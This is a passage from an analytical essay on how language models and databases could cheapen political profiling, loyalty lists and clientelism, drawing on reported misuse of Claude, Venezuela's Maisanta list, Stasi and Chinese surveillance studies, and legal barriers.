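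One unit had seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. It used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude mainly for software engineering. Its software harvested the identities of social media users and linked phone numbers to people, so Claude helped collect and link personal data even when it wasn't analysing anyone's posts.

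The larger unit claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the profiles Claude helped with. Profiling that many people would not have required AI. In Soviet Lithuania in 1973, a KGB department of roughly 26 officers decided about 4,600 clearance applications. At that rate, about 36 officers could handle 6,388 cases in a year, although a full profile might take longer than a clearance.

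Anthropic also reports signs that the units screened candidates for official posts on behalf of the Iranian government. This resembles the teacher's case more than most of the other examples do, but Iran vetted candidates long before language models existed. Anthropic doesn't say how many people the units vetted, whether Claude assessed any of them, or who lost a post as a result.

### A national system built by one consultant

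A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. Claude did the work of engineers rather than analysts. The platform covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can match people to the national biometric register.

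An intelligence officer can request a written dossier on any phone number. A language model on the intelligence service's own computers writes it, so the platform kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant from using Claude. Malian law requires a court order before officials can obtain some of the records used in these dossiers, but the software that writes them does not require one, because the consultant requested it that way.

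The 25 million figure is the number of SIM cards within the system's reach, and some people have more than one. Anthropic doesn't say how many dossiers the service has requested or how accurate they are. It cites reports by Human Rights Watch and the US State Department that Malian security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists, but doesn't link any of those cases to Lakana 360.

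It also doesn't say how many engineers the platform would otherwise have needed. A team of 20 working for two years at $10 an hour would have cost $720,000, which a government could probably afford. Secrecy may have mattered more than saving money, since any of the 20 could have revealed that the state was building a system to get around its own courts.

### Sorting users, voters and staff

The vendor in the table appears to be S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which open-source research describes as an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. Someone working for the company or on its behalf gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, social group and political leaning, with confidence ratings. The platform covered users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, and sorted members of the diaspora into supporters and opponents of the government.

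This is a direct example of loyalty profiling, but Anthropic caught it at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the vendor had used its later stages against real targets. The accuracy of the labels is also doubtful. If each author contributed only one post, Claude had little evidence to judge from, as Lee and colleagues' tests on single texts suggest.

The Malaysian case is closer to party politics. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The operators used Claude to build a system that combined census data, election data and millions of voter records. It profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, focusing on race, religion and royalty. The operators also ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and made up allegations against an opposition politician.

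The platform could suggest which message might stir up a district, but a party can't tell from a constituency's ethnic makeup which voter will return a favour. A Malaysian constituency has roughly 95,000 voters on average, whereas a broker in Township 20 was responsible for ten households besides his own. Anthropic found no sign that the campaign reached real communities, and the operators apparently failed to win a contract they sought from Malaysia's communications regulator.

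Opposition groups can use the same methods. A network linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, collected material from more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran. It grouped them by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, and used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological dossiers on dozens of individuals. The network aimed to tailor messages to the people it profiled. A critic of the Iranian government could plausibly have been in both this group's files and the state's.

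In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user ran content for a radio station created and funded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The user then scored employees' articles against politically slanted criteria and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to dismiss. This is close to patronage, since keeping the job depended on political service, but it concerned one station's staff, and Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone was fired.

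None of these cases shows a party using a language model to decide who gets a food parcel or a public job in return for votes. Parties may seldom do this, or it may be hard to spot, because a broker who asks a chatbot to tidy up a list of names and favours would look much like any other office worker.

### What the United States has confirmed

The US government openly reviews visa holders' social media, but the role of language models is much less clear. Since 2019, nearly all visa applicants have had to list their social media accounts, so they do most of the work of linking the accounts to their identities themselves. In June 2025, the State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public. In August, it said that all of the more than 55 million people with valid visas were subject to continuous vetting.

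Reading 55 million files at two hours each would take about 61,000 staff-years, so thoroughly reviewing everyone's posts would require software. But continuous vetting could also mean checking names against arrest and overstay records, which doesn't require a language model.

In March 2025, Axios reported that a State Department programme called "Catch and Revoke" would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for apparent support for Hamas. The claim about AI comes mainly from unnamed officials. Axios did not establish whether the system used a language model, how accurate it was or how many people lost visas because of it.

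In sworn testimony at a federal trial that July, a senior Homeland Security official described a more manual process. Analysts had worked through a list of about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hostility to Israel. They wrote reports on between 100 and 200 of those people. The website had already collected the information and attached it to names, which spared the government much of the work. In September, the judge ruled that officials had unlawfully targeted non-citizens for their political speech.

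At least one of the best-known targets, the student Rümeysa Öztürk, had published her views under her own name in an article she co-wrote for her university newspaper. Immigration officers detained her in March 2025.

The evidence about monitoring federal staff is weaker. In April 2025, Reuters reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to monitor employees' communications, including for language hostile to Trump or Musk. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and couldn't independently confirm that anyone was using such a system. The EPA said it was considering AI to make the agency more efficient, but denied using it to make personnel decisions with Musk's team.

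If the report was right, this would be an early example of the monitoring that Nagawa fears will make civil servants easier to control. Even if it was wrong, staff who heard the warning had reason to be careful about what they wrote. Nobody has shown that the EPA punished an employee because of something AI found in a message.

The agency punished open dissent in July 2025, when it put about 140 employees on leave after they signed a public letter criticising its leadership. It could identify them without AI because their names were on the letter.

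## What rulers gain once they have a list

The EPA could identify its critics because they had signed a letter. Venezuela's government once had a similar list of more than three million names, the closest past example of a ruler suddenly getting a loyalty list at almost no cost.

### Three million signatures in Venezuela

Between 2002 and 2004, opponents of President Hugo Chávez organised three petitions for a vote on removing him. About 4.7 million people signed at least one. Judges and election officials threw out the first two, but the third led to a recall vote in August 2004, which Chávez won with 59%.

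The signatures were never secret. Chávez warned on national television that anyone who signed against him would be "registered for history", with an identity card number and a fingerprint. Luis Tascón, a pro-government legislator, posted the signers' names on a website, officially to let people check whether someone had forged their signature.

In the spring of 2004, the third list became a simple computer program called Maisanta. An official could type in an identity card number and see whether that person had signed, along with their address, date of birth and use of government social programmes. The program covered all 12.4 million registered voters and marked about 3.2 million of them as signers. After the recall vote, the lists were removed from the web, but the government distributed Maisanta throughout the public sector.

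In *The Price of Political Opposition*, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011) used the database to test whether signers suffered. They matched it to Venezuela's national household surveys by sex, date of birth and neighbourhood, then compared signers' work and pay with other people's. The gap hardly changed until 2004. Signers' earnings then fell by about 5% relative to everyone else's, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

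An earlier version (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) puts the fall in employment at 1.5 points. It also finds that people who signed the third petition, the one in Maisanta, lost 7–9% of their earnings. Those who signed only the first or second had no measurable loss, even though Tascón's website had named them too. People who signed only the third petition lost about as much as those who had also signed an earlier one.

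This is good evidence that the software mattered. All the names had been public, but the third list was the only one officials could search in seconds. But the third petition was also the one that forced the vote, so officials may have resented its signers most.

Signers had more schooling than other people and tended to work in certain occupations, so a slump in those jobs could have looked like punishment. Hsieh and colleagues checked the earnings of non-signers with similar schooling or jobs and found no comparable fall.

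Signers became 1.7 percentage points less likely to work in the public sector, a drop of about a tenth, and more likely to work informally. The drop in public employment can't explain most of the loss in earnings, because even if everyone who left a public job had lost half their pay, signers' average earnings would have fallen by less than 1%. Signers also moved into occupations that paid about 3% less, which suggests that many lost promotions or better jobs elsewhere. The surveys don't show who made the decisions about jobs and promotions. In a separate survey in 2008, 24% of people who had changed jobs after a layoff blamed their political opinions, but only about 160 of the 1,248 respondents had changed jobs.

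The government probably needed few extra staff to do this, because personnel offices were already deciding whom to hire and promote, and Maisanta added one quick search to each decision. The study doesn't count the officials involved.

It is less clear whether the punishment made anyone more obedient. Hsieh and colleagues didn't measure that. The threats beforehand didn't stop the petition. The third drive, held after Chávez's television warning, collected nearly 3.5 million signatures, up from 2.8 million in the second. When election officials questioned 1.2 million of the signatures, more than half of the voters affected turned up in person to sign again.

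The study's simple model offers one explanation. A person signs if opposing Chávez is worth more to them than π*P*, where *P* is the punishment and π is the chance that Chávez stays in office to inflict it. If *P* is 5% of someone's pay and they think he has an even chance of losing, their expected loss is only 2.5% of their pay. The same list should deter more people once the ruler looks secure.

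### How far Maisanta resembles an AI list

Maisanta didn't use AI. The petition's signers had declared their views and shown their identity cards, so nobody had to infer those views from their letters, as a language model would today. The program only made them easy to look up. The case therefore shows what officials may do once they can easily get a judgment of everyone's loyalty, but not that a language model could make that judgment as reliably.

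Suppose there had been no petition, and a model had predicted from people's writing which voters would have signed. If it had been right about 80% of signers and 80% of non-signers, it would have missed about 640,000 of the 3.2 million signers and wrongly listed 1.8 million other people, so roughly four in ten names on the list would have been wrong. Officials might still have used the list, but they would have been refusing jobs to many of Chávez's own voters.

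A model-made list could also be worse for citizens because it would be harder to avoid. Venezuelans could stay off Maisanta by not signing the petition, and many presumably did. A government that profiles people from their posts and messages doesn't have to wait for a petition, and it can update the list every month.

### Denser spying in East Germany

Surveillance may also make people warier, even if they never lose a job. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) tests this by studying East Germans after reunification. The share of people who informed for the Stasi in the 1980s ranged from 0.12% to 1.03% across counties. Comparing these counties directly would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where it expected trouble.

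The researchers got around this by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. East Germany's districts had almost no political power, since the central government decided nearly everything, but each district's Stasi office chose its own methods, and some recruited far more informers than others. Two neighbouring counties could therefore be very similar except in how heavily the Stasi recruited informers there.

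Lichter and colleagues compared such neighbours. They also predicted each county's density of informers from the average in the rest of its district, to exclude factors specific to that county. They then used surveys up to 2010 to track how people who had lived in these counties before the Wall fell fared.

In an earlier version, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) estimated the effects of a one-standard-deviation increase in surveillance, which would mean about 110 more informers in a county of 80,000 people. People from the more heavily watched county earned 84 euros less a month and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They trusted strangers less, took less interest in politics and were less likely to say they would vote. They also had less education, which seems to account for much of the economic loss.

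Spying can keep people out of politics long after it ends. That doesn't mean it made them loyal, and it didn't save East Germany's government in 1989.

The estimates also include the effects of everything a busy Stasi office did. People knew that a friend or colleague might be an informer, and software that reads posts wouldn't damage friendships in quite the same way. But the state also used informers' reports to deny critics, and often their relatives, university places and promotions. A government could impose those punishments just as easily with a list from a language model.

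Dictatorships now seldom rely on large-scale spying by people, and Xu argues that one reason is the damage it does to trust and economic growth. China may be an exception, if Pei is right that it still has millions of informants.

### More repression and less welfare in China

Xu also tested what Chinese local governments did when they got better information. The Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998, gave local police population databases, identity card scanners in hotels and stations, and software that searched websites for keywords. If a petitioner on the police watch list booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted local police, who sent officers to stop the trip.

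About 40 of China's 320 or so prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005. Xu compared counties in those prefectures with counties elsewhere, before and after the phase was finished. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts ended up 3.6–11.6% higher where the system was complete. The range comes from two statistical methods, one likely to understate the effect and the other to overstate it. These budgets mostly exclude the cost of the system itself, so better information seems to have led local governments to spend more on enforcement.

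In the second phase, the authorities installed surveillance cameras in 660 pilot counties. The number of political prisoners there almost doubled relative to other counties. But the average county had only 0.13 new political prisoners a year, so the increase was about 60 people a year across all the pilot counties. That figure includes only detentions that human rights groups knew about. By 2017 the difference had disappeared, perhaps because the police had already arrested most dissidents or the rest had learned to hide.

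Counties that had completed the first phase also increased their spending on welfare and agriculture more slowly than other counties. The shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so a shift of money to the police doesn't fully explain it. This fits Xu's theory that rulers who can find their opponents will repress more and do less to buy off everyone else.

The evidence on repression is stronger than the evidence on buying people off. The first phase had no clear effect on education spending, and the cameras had no clear effect on the number of welfare centres or school pupils. The number of hospital beds and grain production grew more slowly in counties with cameras. But grain production is an odd measure of how much a government gives people, and it may have slowed because these counties were losing farmland to new buildings.

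The theory is also about benefits that everyone gets, and it treats rewards for individuals as too expensive because the ruler has to pay each person separately. Cheap profiling could make individual rewards affordable by helping a party pick out the few people worth paying. Ordinary citizens might then lose benefits while the party's supporters gain them. Xu's data can't rule out that local governments were already shifting benefits in this way.

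### Face recognition and the next protest

In Xu's study, better information went with more spending on enforcement, but *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found some evidence that later technology let Chinese police hire fewer people. The study combined news reports of 9,267 protests and other signs of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of local government purchases. Police usually bought more face recognition in the three months after an outbreak of unrest.

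The places with the most unrest also buy the most surveillance technology, which makes it hard to tell whether the technology works. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which the police can't control. They estimated which local weather conditions made unrest more likely, especially on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China.

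Unrest increased in such weather, but the increase was a quarter smaller in places where the stock of face recognition was one standard deviation larger. The reduction was about half where the police had also bought many cameras. Cameras alone had no effect. Neither did face recognition bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies, so the result probably doesn't just reflect calmer, better-run cities. The main estimate is fairly imprecise, though, and in its simplest form is only just distinguishable from zero.

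Police hiring was lower a year after the purchases, and more of the recruits were desk officers rather than patrol officers. This is the best evidence so far that identifying people more easily can reduce unrest without a matching increase in enforcers. The drop in hiring doesn't necessarily contradict Xu's finding, which covers an earlier period and measures spending. A police force can hire fewer people but spend more on equipment.

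*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, supports part of this. It used 8.2 million street images to map surveillance cameras across China, then compared the map with the locations of 136,330 protests. Cities whose authorities had bought face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras without face recognition made no reliable difference to a city's total number of protests. They reduced protests only within about 200 metres of a camera, and some of those protests may have moved a few streets away.

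The paper's explanation is that face recognition lets the authorities find organisers and stop them before a protest grows. That still takes officers, but far fewer than policing a crowd does. If ten people organise a march of 5,000, the police can send twenty officers to visit the organisers or several hundred to face the march.

None of these studies tested language models. Face recognition helps police find people they are already looking for, whereas a language model could suggest new targets, some of them wrongly. If a model could identify organisers from their messages, police might spend less effort dispersing crowds, but studies of face recognition can't show whether they would.

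### Punishment by officers and punishment by database

The resources a government needs to act on a list depend greatly on the punishment. An arrest needs police officers and a cell, and often a prosecutor. Following someone around needs even more people. But a government can refuse someone a passport, building permit, university place, public job or pension payment, or a promotion like the teacher's, by changing an entry in a database that officials already consult.

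The table uses the earlier example of 10 million adults, 1% of whom end up on the list, and adds the cost of punishing that 1% to the cost of reading files. Human readers cost $20 a file, and GPT-6 Luna costs $0.006. In the first punishment, five people watch each flagged adult for ten working days, at $10 an hour. The second is a database entry that takes a clerk six minutes.

| Punishment | Total cost with human readers | Total cost with a language model | Saving |
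|---|---|---|---|
| Five watchers for ten working days | $600 million | $400 million | 33% |
| Database entry | $200.1 million | $0.16 million | 99.9% |

With human readers, the government would spend $2,000 on reading for every name it found, then a dollar on refusing that person a permit. Few governments would think that worthwhile. A language model would make the scheme cheap by cutting the cost of reading to 60 cents per name. Having officers spend two hours checking each flagged name would add $2 million, but the government would still save about 99% compared with using human readers. Cheaper reading would not reduce the cost of having people watched, which would still be $400 million.

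Punishing people through a database also depends on fewer people who might refuse to help. The director of the Elfa factory in Vilnius could put off dismissing unreliable workers for years because the KGB needed him to dismiss them. He would have had less choice if a ministry computer had stopped paying their wages.

In the Henan banking case, city investigators found that officials had turned the health codes of 1,317 depositors red, and five officials were punished for it. Guards and station staff still had to turn people away, but they already checked everyone's code and didn't need to know why a particular one was red.

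These punishments only work on people who want something from the state. In Venezuela before the petitions, about 17% of workers had public jobs and 44% worked informally, often with no personnel office that could punish them. Punishing someone can also weaken the government's power over them. A teacher who hopes for a promotion might be careful, but once she has been fired, the education ministry has little left to take away.

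Rulers also cannot clear protesters from a street by blocking their salaries. Iran's rulers had cameras in January 2026 but still needed gunmen. Punishments carried out through a database are better suited to quieter times, when rulers want to keep opponents poor, out of important jobs and unable to travel. Rulers can also use a database to give rewards, as Venezuela did with the benefit card it introduced later.

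### The risk of backlash

Refusing someone's application, even by mistake, usually causes less anger than arresting them. Xu argues that rulers have good reason to keep repression discreet, because visible repression can provoke a backlash and teach people to hide their opinions.

But a punishment that nobody notices can't deter anyone. If the teacher thinks she lost the promotion to a better candidate, she has no reason to stop complaining about power cuts. The government has kept a critic out of a senior job without making her or her colleagues any more obedient. Rulers can get some of both effects by publicising a few cases and hiding the rest, though people who hear about those few may start to suspect that every rejection is political.

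Low costs could also tempt rulers to punish too many people. Police have to choose their targets because each arrest takes up scarce officers, but when each refusal costs a dollar, an official can lower the threshold and add a million doubtful names in an afternoon. Many of those people will be harmless, and nobody will meet them before the punishment takes effect, whereas an arresting officer might notice that he has the wrong person.

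The errors may stay hidden for a long time if people can't see the list. China's health codes were easier to check because people could see the colour on their own phones and compare it with their neighbours'. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite research on "algorithm aversion", which suggests that people become less willing to defer to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. A loyalty list could likewise stop frightening people if it leaked and they saw that it marked many of the government's own supporters as disloyal.

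A list can be expensive even if it causes no protests. Hsieh and colleagues estimate that Maisanta cost Venezuela about 3% of its GDP by pushing people into jobs that suited them less. They assumed that employers lost as much as workers did, so they doubled the 5% loss in signers' earnings, then multiplied the result by the third of adults who had signed. That assumption is a guess, and the true figure could be much lower. But signers had about nine months more schooling than other people on average, so keeping them out of good jobs probably wasted some of the country's skills. Little of that loss would have appeared in the budget of whoever ran the list.

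## Whether software could replace the local broker

A ruler who wants to punish the people on a list like Maisanta can leave much of the work to personnel offices. A party that wants to reward voters usually has no such office, so it relies on brokers. Brokers do much more than keep lists, and a model with access to a party's records and the state's welfare records could do only some of their work.

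| Task | Could a model do it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing voters | Often, for party support | A rule based on newspaper polls matched council presidents in Rajasthan |
| Choosing whom to pay | Partly | Sorting a list is easy, but predicting who will return a favour may not be |
| Delivering the benefit | Yes for money, no for most goods and favours | Mexico has paid millions of families through bank accounts |
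| Persuading | Partly | Chatbots have shifted voters' preferences in experiments |
| Turning people out | Partly | Software can find people who haven't voted, but can't drive them to the polls |
| Checking | Yes for turnout and public support, if someone records them, but not for votes | Venezuela's benefit card and petition database |
| Being trusted | Probably not | Many Argentines say they would go to a party representative in a crisis |

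Choosing whom to pay would be hard to automate. Welfare records show who is poor, old or pregnant, which helps a party guess who needs money, but not who feels obliged to return a favour. Paraguay's brokers learned that from gossip. A model trained on past campaigns would need to learn from how the people who were paid voted, which the secret ballot hides. Duarte and colleagues note that polling stations in Paraguay mix people from several villages, so a party can't even see how one village voted.

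There is better evidence that software can persuade voters. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, conversations with chatbots moved some voters' preferences by up to about four points on a 100-point scale in the United States, and by about ten in Canada and Poland. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, whereas a voter who gets an unexpected message from a party can ignore it.

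### Why party leaders might want to replace brokers

Brokers cost parties more than their wages. *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (Stokes, Dunning and colleagues, 2012), a draft of their 2013 book, reports a survey of 800 Argentine brokers, some of them city councillors. The survey asked how many brokers out of ten keep benefits that the party meant for voters. More than 90% of those who answered said that at least some did, and nearly a quarter of the sample said half did. These are guesses about colleagues, and they don't show how much each broker takes. Because nobody can collect signed receipts for bribes, brokers in Paraguay don't have to account for the money.

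Even honest brokers may spend the party's money badly. Leaders often judge a broker by the size of the crowd he brings to a rally, and people who already support the party are the cheapest to bring. The broker builds a following this way, while the party pays for votes it would have won anyway.

Brokers can also change sides. Stokes and colleagues asked what a broker would do if a leader gave the broker's resources to somebody else. Half of the brokers surveyed said he would stop mobilising voters, join another faction or join another party. But the most common single answer was that he would get angry and do nothing, and 71% of the brokers had never changed parties. Disloyalty is a risk to leaders, though perhaps a smaller one than stories about it suggest.

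Direct payments avoid these problems but create another. Suppose brokers pass on a share *k* of the money, and a share *r* of the people they choose respond by supporting the party. If a direct payment arrives in full but only a share *d* of recipients respond, it wins more support for the same money when

*d* > *k* × *r*.

If brokers keep a quarter of the money and half of the people they pay respond, direct payments are better if more than 37.5% of recipients respond. This calculation leaves out brokers' wages, which would favour direct payments, and their other work, which would favour brokers. A welfare programme with fixed rules may fall short of 37.5% because it has to pay every eligible person, including firm opponents and people who would have supported the party for nothing. Profiling could raise that share by helping leaders choose recipients, but they would then have to break the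 programme's rules, which might be visible in the payment records.

Party leaders have got rid of brokers before, in nineteenth-century Britain. Candidates there hired agents to buy votes and often suspected those agents of cheating them. Stokes and colleagues count an average of 67 formal charges of electoral corruption after each election between 1832 and 1880, but only nine between 1885 and 1900. They argue that larger electorates, higher incomes, the secret ballot and cheaper ways to reach voters made agents a poor investment, so leaders of both main parties backed a law in 1883 that strictly limited campaign spending.

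Language models make it even cheaper to reach voters directly. But British parties competed more on policy instead of finding a more efficient way to buy votes, so a party that drops its brokers may be giving up clientelism rather than automating it.

### What a broker offers that a file doesn't

In Argentina, 62% of the voters Stokes and colleagues surveyed said they would turn to a party representative for help with a serious family problem, such as one involving work or health. Brokers find people medicine, mattresses, roofing materials and sometimes jobs. A boss in Tammany Hall, the Democratic machine that dominated New York City politics for decades, described going to fires to find shelter and clothes for families who had lost their homes. A party could use a model to learn that a house had burned down, but someone would still have to find the family shelter and clothes.

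Trust also matters because the party often promises to deliver its side of the bargain later. About three-quarters of the Argentine sample doubted that politicians would keep their promises. A broker who has lived in the village for decades has to face his neighbours if the fertiliser never comes, while a chatbot doesn't. Some deals also work only if nobody writes them down. The party boss can tell the teacher over coffee that he expects her colleagues at the next rally, but the same request in a text message could end up in a newspaper or a court.

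If software always paid voters on time, they might come to trust it to pay them but feel they owed the party nothing. Even a grateful voter could use the secret ballot to vote as she liked.

Leaders could instead keep their brokers and use software to monitor them. In Florencio Varela, part of Greater Buenos Aires, the mayor kept a database of brokers with the phone numbers of some of their voters. The mayor's office occasionally rang a few of these voters to ask whether their benefits had arrived. An AI system could ring every voter in the database. Transcribing 10,000 three-minute calls at $0.27 an hour would cost $135, not counting phone charges or the software that speaks to the voters.

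Such checks could change how parties pay brokers. *Incentivizing Brokers in Clientelist Parties* presents a formal model in which a party can reward brokers for the votes in their area or for the effort it thinks they made. Rewarding effort works best when the party can judge it fairly precisely, and the calls would help it do that. But almost half of the Argentine brokers said a leader would find it difficult or very difficult to take resources away from a broker, even one with few voters, so a leader may still need a broker he knows is stealing.

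### Venezuela's benefit card

Venezuela has gone furthest in using computers to link benefits to politics. At the end of 2016, President Nicolás Maduro's government introduced the Carnet de la Patria, or Fatherland Card, an identity card that it used to distribute subsidised food. According to Penfold's *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela’s Elections* (2018), the card also connected to data on a person's housing, health care, public employment and cash transfers.

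In the October 2017 regional elections, people renewed their cards at booths called Red Points, which the government had put beside polling stations. By late afternoon, the software showed staff at the booths who hadn't come, and the staff contacted those people to persuade them to renew their cards and vote.

It is less certain whether people had to vote to keep their food. Axios' *Votes for butter* (2018) states as fact that Venezuelans had to prove they had voted before they could have a box. Penfold more cautiously describes reports that some booths required it, and adds that nobody could confirm this nationwide. Some voters said they had to leave their cards at the booth while they voted, which could easily have made them doubt that the ballot was secret. None of this shows that the card recorded how anyone voted.

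It is also unclear how much the card helped the government. Penfold reports that 63% of people registered for the food programme voted, compared with about 61% nationally. Among those who voted, 60% of people in the programme backed the government, compared with 54% of all voters. These gaps are small, and government supporters may have been keener to register for the programme. But many people in the programme were poor and might have stayed at home without it.

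Experts working for the opposition surveyed 1,200 people by telephone, and 31% of the opposition supporters who used the card said they had voted for the government. Penfold thinks the card swayed them, but gives no figure for opposition supporters who didn't have one. He also mentions other possible explanations for the government's gains, including ballot stuffing.

The evidence that elections affect who gets food is stronger. *How Clientelism Works* (2023) studied the state of Barinas, which unexpectedly had to repeat its election for governor in 2022. Voters there became more likely to receive food packages than a comparison group. The government seems to have handed out more food when it needed votes, but that doesn't prove it took food away from people who voted against it.

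Caracas Chronicles' *Freedom of Choice Starts at the Stomach* (2021) reports that only 38% of Venezuelan households received the government's food box every month in 2020, and that many people blamed politics for the missing boxes. Some may have been right, but a government short of food would have missed many households anyway. Even if the belief is wrong, it could make people careful about what they do politically.

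### Beneficiary lists in India

Indian parties use lists of welfare recipients to decide whom to contact. The governing BJP calls these people *labharthis*, or beneficiaries, and its workers have visited and phoned to remind them which government paid for their gas connection or toilet. A database is useful for this outreach, but the outreach isn't clientelism if the party worker who claims credit for a bank transfer has no power to stop it.

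Some parties have come closer to a conditional offer. In May 2024, India's Election Commission told parties to stop registering voters, sometimes under the guise of surveys, for benefits promised after the election. Stokes and colleagues describe a similar offer from 2011, when the campaign of a candidate for governor of the State of Mexico gave out more than two million bank-style cards, called La Efectiva, that would start to pay for benefits if he won. The offer depended on the result rather than on any one person's vote, so the campaign didn't need to check how anyone voted.

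The best evidence of political favouritism in India concerns local politicians rather than databases. In the southern state of Karnataka, Stokes and colleagues found that village councils gave members of the council president's party more than their share of jobs and benefits. These members were also 13 percentage points more likely to say that a party had given them a gift in return for turning out to vote.

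### Hungary's party databases

In the autumn of 2025, someone published the personal details of about 200,000 people who had registered with an app belonging to Tisza, then Hungary's main opposition party. Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian Tisza supporters mapped online* describes an interactive map that let anyone look up users by name or house by house. A politician from the governing party, Fidesz, visited one user's home.

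The list was a rough guide to loyalty, because the app was for taking part in the party's primaries and following its events, and a journalist might have registered for professional reasons. Verfassungsblog (2025) reports that pro-government media quickly published the names of journalists, political analysts and artists on the list.

The most serious allegation is that officials used the list to dismiss people. *A rendőrség megerősítette, hogy egy volt államtitkárt gyanúsítanak* (Mészáros, 2026) reports that police questioned a former state secretary in September 2026 on suspicion of misusing personal data. The broadcaster RTL reported that investigators believe this official approved the dismissal of justice ministry staff who had downloaded the app. No court has ruled on the case. If the allegation is true, the ministry reversed the usual form of patronage by using an opposition party's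 database to take jobs away, and it did so without a broker or a language model.

Portfolio's *Egy éve nyomoznak a Tisza Világ adatszivárgás-ügyben, de gyanúsított továbbra sincs* (2026) reported in November that police still had no suspect in the leak itself after a year. Hungary's data protection authority fined the publisher Mediaworks 50 million forints, about $160,000, because three of its outlets had linked to the map. The exposure didn't stop Tisza from winning the 2026 election, though it may have frightened some individual users.

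Fidesz has large databases of its own. When prosecutors seized its servers in July 2026, former prime minister Viktor Orbán said the servers held the party's membership register, all its correspondence and a considerable part of its databases (Illik, 2026, *Orbán Viktor*). The prosecutors were investigating embezzlement, so the seizure isn't evidence that the party misused voters' data.

Two other claims bear more directly on how the party got such data. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that the Hungarian government had sent political messages using contact details it had collected for other purposes, such as Covid vaccination. *Választási csalás történhetett Magyarországon, feljelentést tett a TASZ* (Kreivich, 2026) reports that the rights group TASZ has filed a criminal complaint about electoral fraud. TASZ suspects that someone took people's details when Fidesz handed out food parcels,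 then used them to register those people as ethnic minority voters without their knowledge. If so, the people handing out parcels may also have been collecting data.

None of these Venezuelan, Indian or Hungarian systems is known to have relied on a language model. The Malaysian platform did, but no case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, including that one, shows a party trading benefits for votes.

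### Helping people claim benefits without a broker

AI could also weaken brokers by helping the people who depend on them. Much of a broker's work is finding out which programme a family qualifies for, filling in the form and knowing which office to visit. Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy* that cheap access to knowledge could shift power from politicians to citizens. Page mainly has in mind citizens checking politicians' claims, but the same reasoning applies to a widow who wants to know whether she can get a pension.

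Andhra Pradesh has tried a version of this without relying on volunteers' monthly visits. In January 2025, the government that had replaced the YSR Congress Party's launched Mana Mitra, a WhatsApp service that offered 161 public services at first, including certificates and bill payments. People can use it without asking a neighbour who works for the government. But the state runs the service, so officials may be able to see who asked for what.

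Evidence from Brazil suggests that when people are less vulnerable, they rely less on politicians. In *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2017) studied a programme that built water cisterns for randomly chosen households in drought-prone areas. People with cisterns asked politicians for fewer private favours, especially those who had probably been in clientelist relationships before. Votes for incumbent mayors also fell. An AI assistant might have a similar effect if it helped families get money they could count on, but telling them about a benefit that never arrives would change little.

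Removing the broker doesn't necessarily hurt the party in power. Mexico's Progresa programme paid poor mothers directly if they kept their children in school and took them to medical checkups. De La O's *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* used the programme's randomised rollout and found that early enrolment raised turnout and the incumbent party's share of the vote in 2000. Other political scientists, including Kosuke Imai and Gary King, have disputed that finding. Even if De La O is right, voters who are grateful for a payment that continues after the election are much freer than voters who are threatened with losing it.

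An assistant also can't help much where officials ignore the rules. Stokes and colleagues cite a study of an emergency food programme in Argentina, which found that politicians had interfered with the list of recipients in 85 of 127 municipalities. A chatbot could have told a family that it qualified and filled in the form, but the mayor's office could still have removed the family from the list.

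## Whether law and company rules can make profiling costly again

Mayors in Argentina could interfere with a food programme's list because nobody made them follow the programme's rules. Where officials have to follow rules, the law can restore some of the labour that used to protect people from profiling. Suppose the government in the earlier example needed a warrant to read each of its 10 million files. At ten hours per application, officers would need about 56,000 staff-years to prepare them all, five times as long as people would need to read the files. A language model could draft each application in seconds, but a judge would still have to consider it. At 15 minutes per application, this would take about 1,400 judges a year.

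A rule that only requires officials to write something down is much weaker, because language models make paperwork cheap too.

| Barrier | Step it makes more expensive | Whom it binds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on buying personal data (proposed) | Collecting | Federal agencies | Congress hasn't passed it |
| US limits on searching intercepted messages | Collecting and judging | Intelligence agencies and the FBI | Models may find people without a search for their names |
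| EU ban on social scoring | Deciding | Public bodies and companies | National security is exempt |
| EU data-protection law | Collecting, tying and judging | Parties, employers and most public bodies | Slow enforcement and several exceptions |
| AI companies' usage rules | Judging, and building the software | Their own customers | Open-weight models |
| Job protection for public employees | Carrying out | Personnel offices | Officials can invent another reason |
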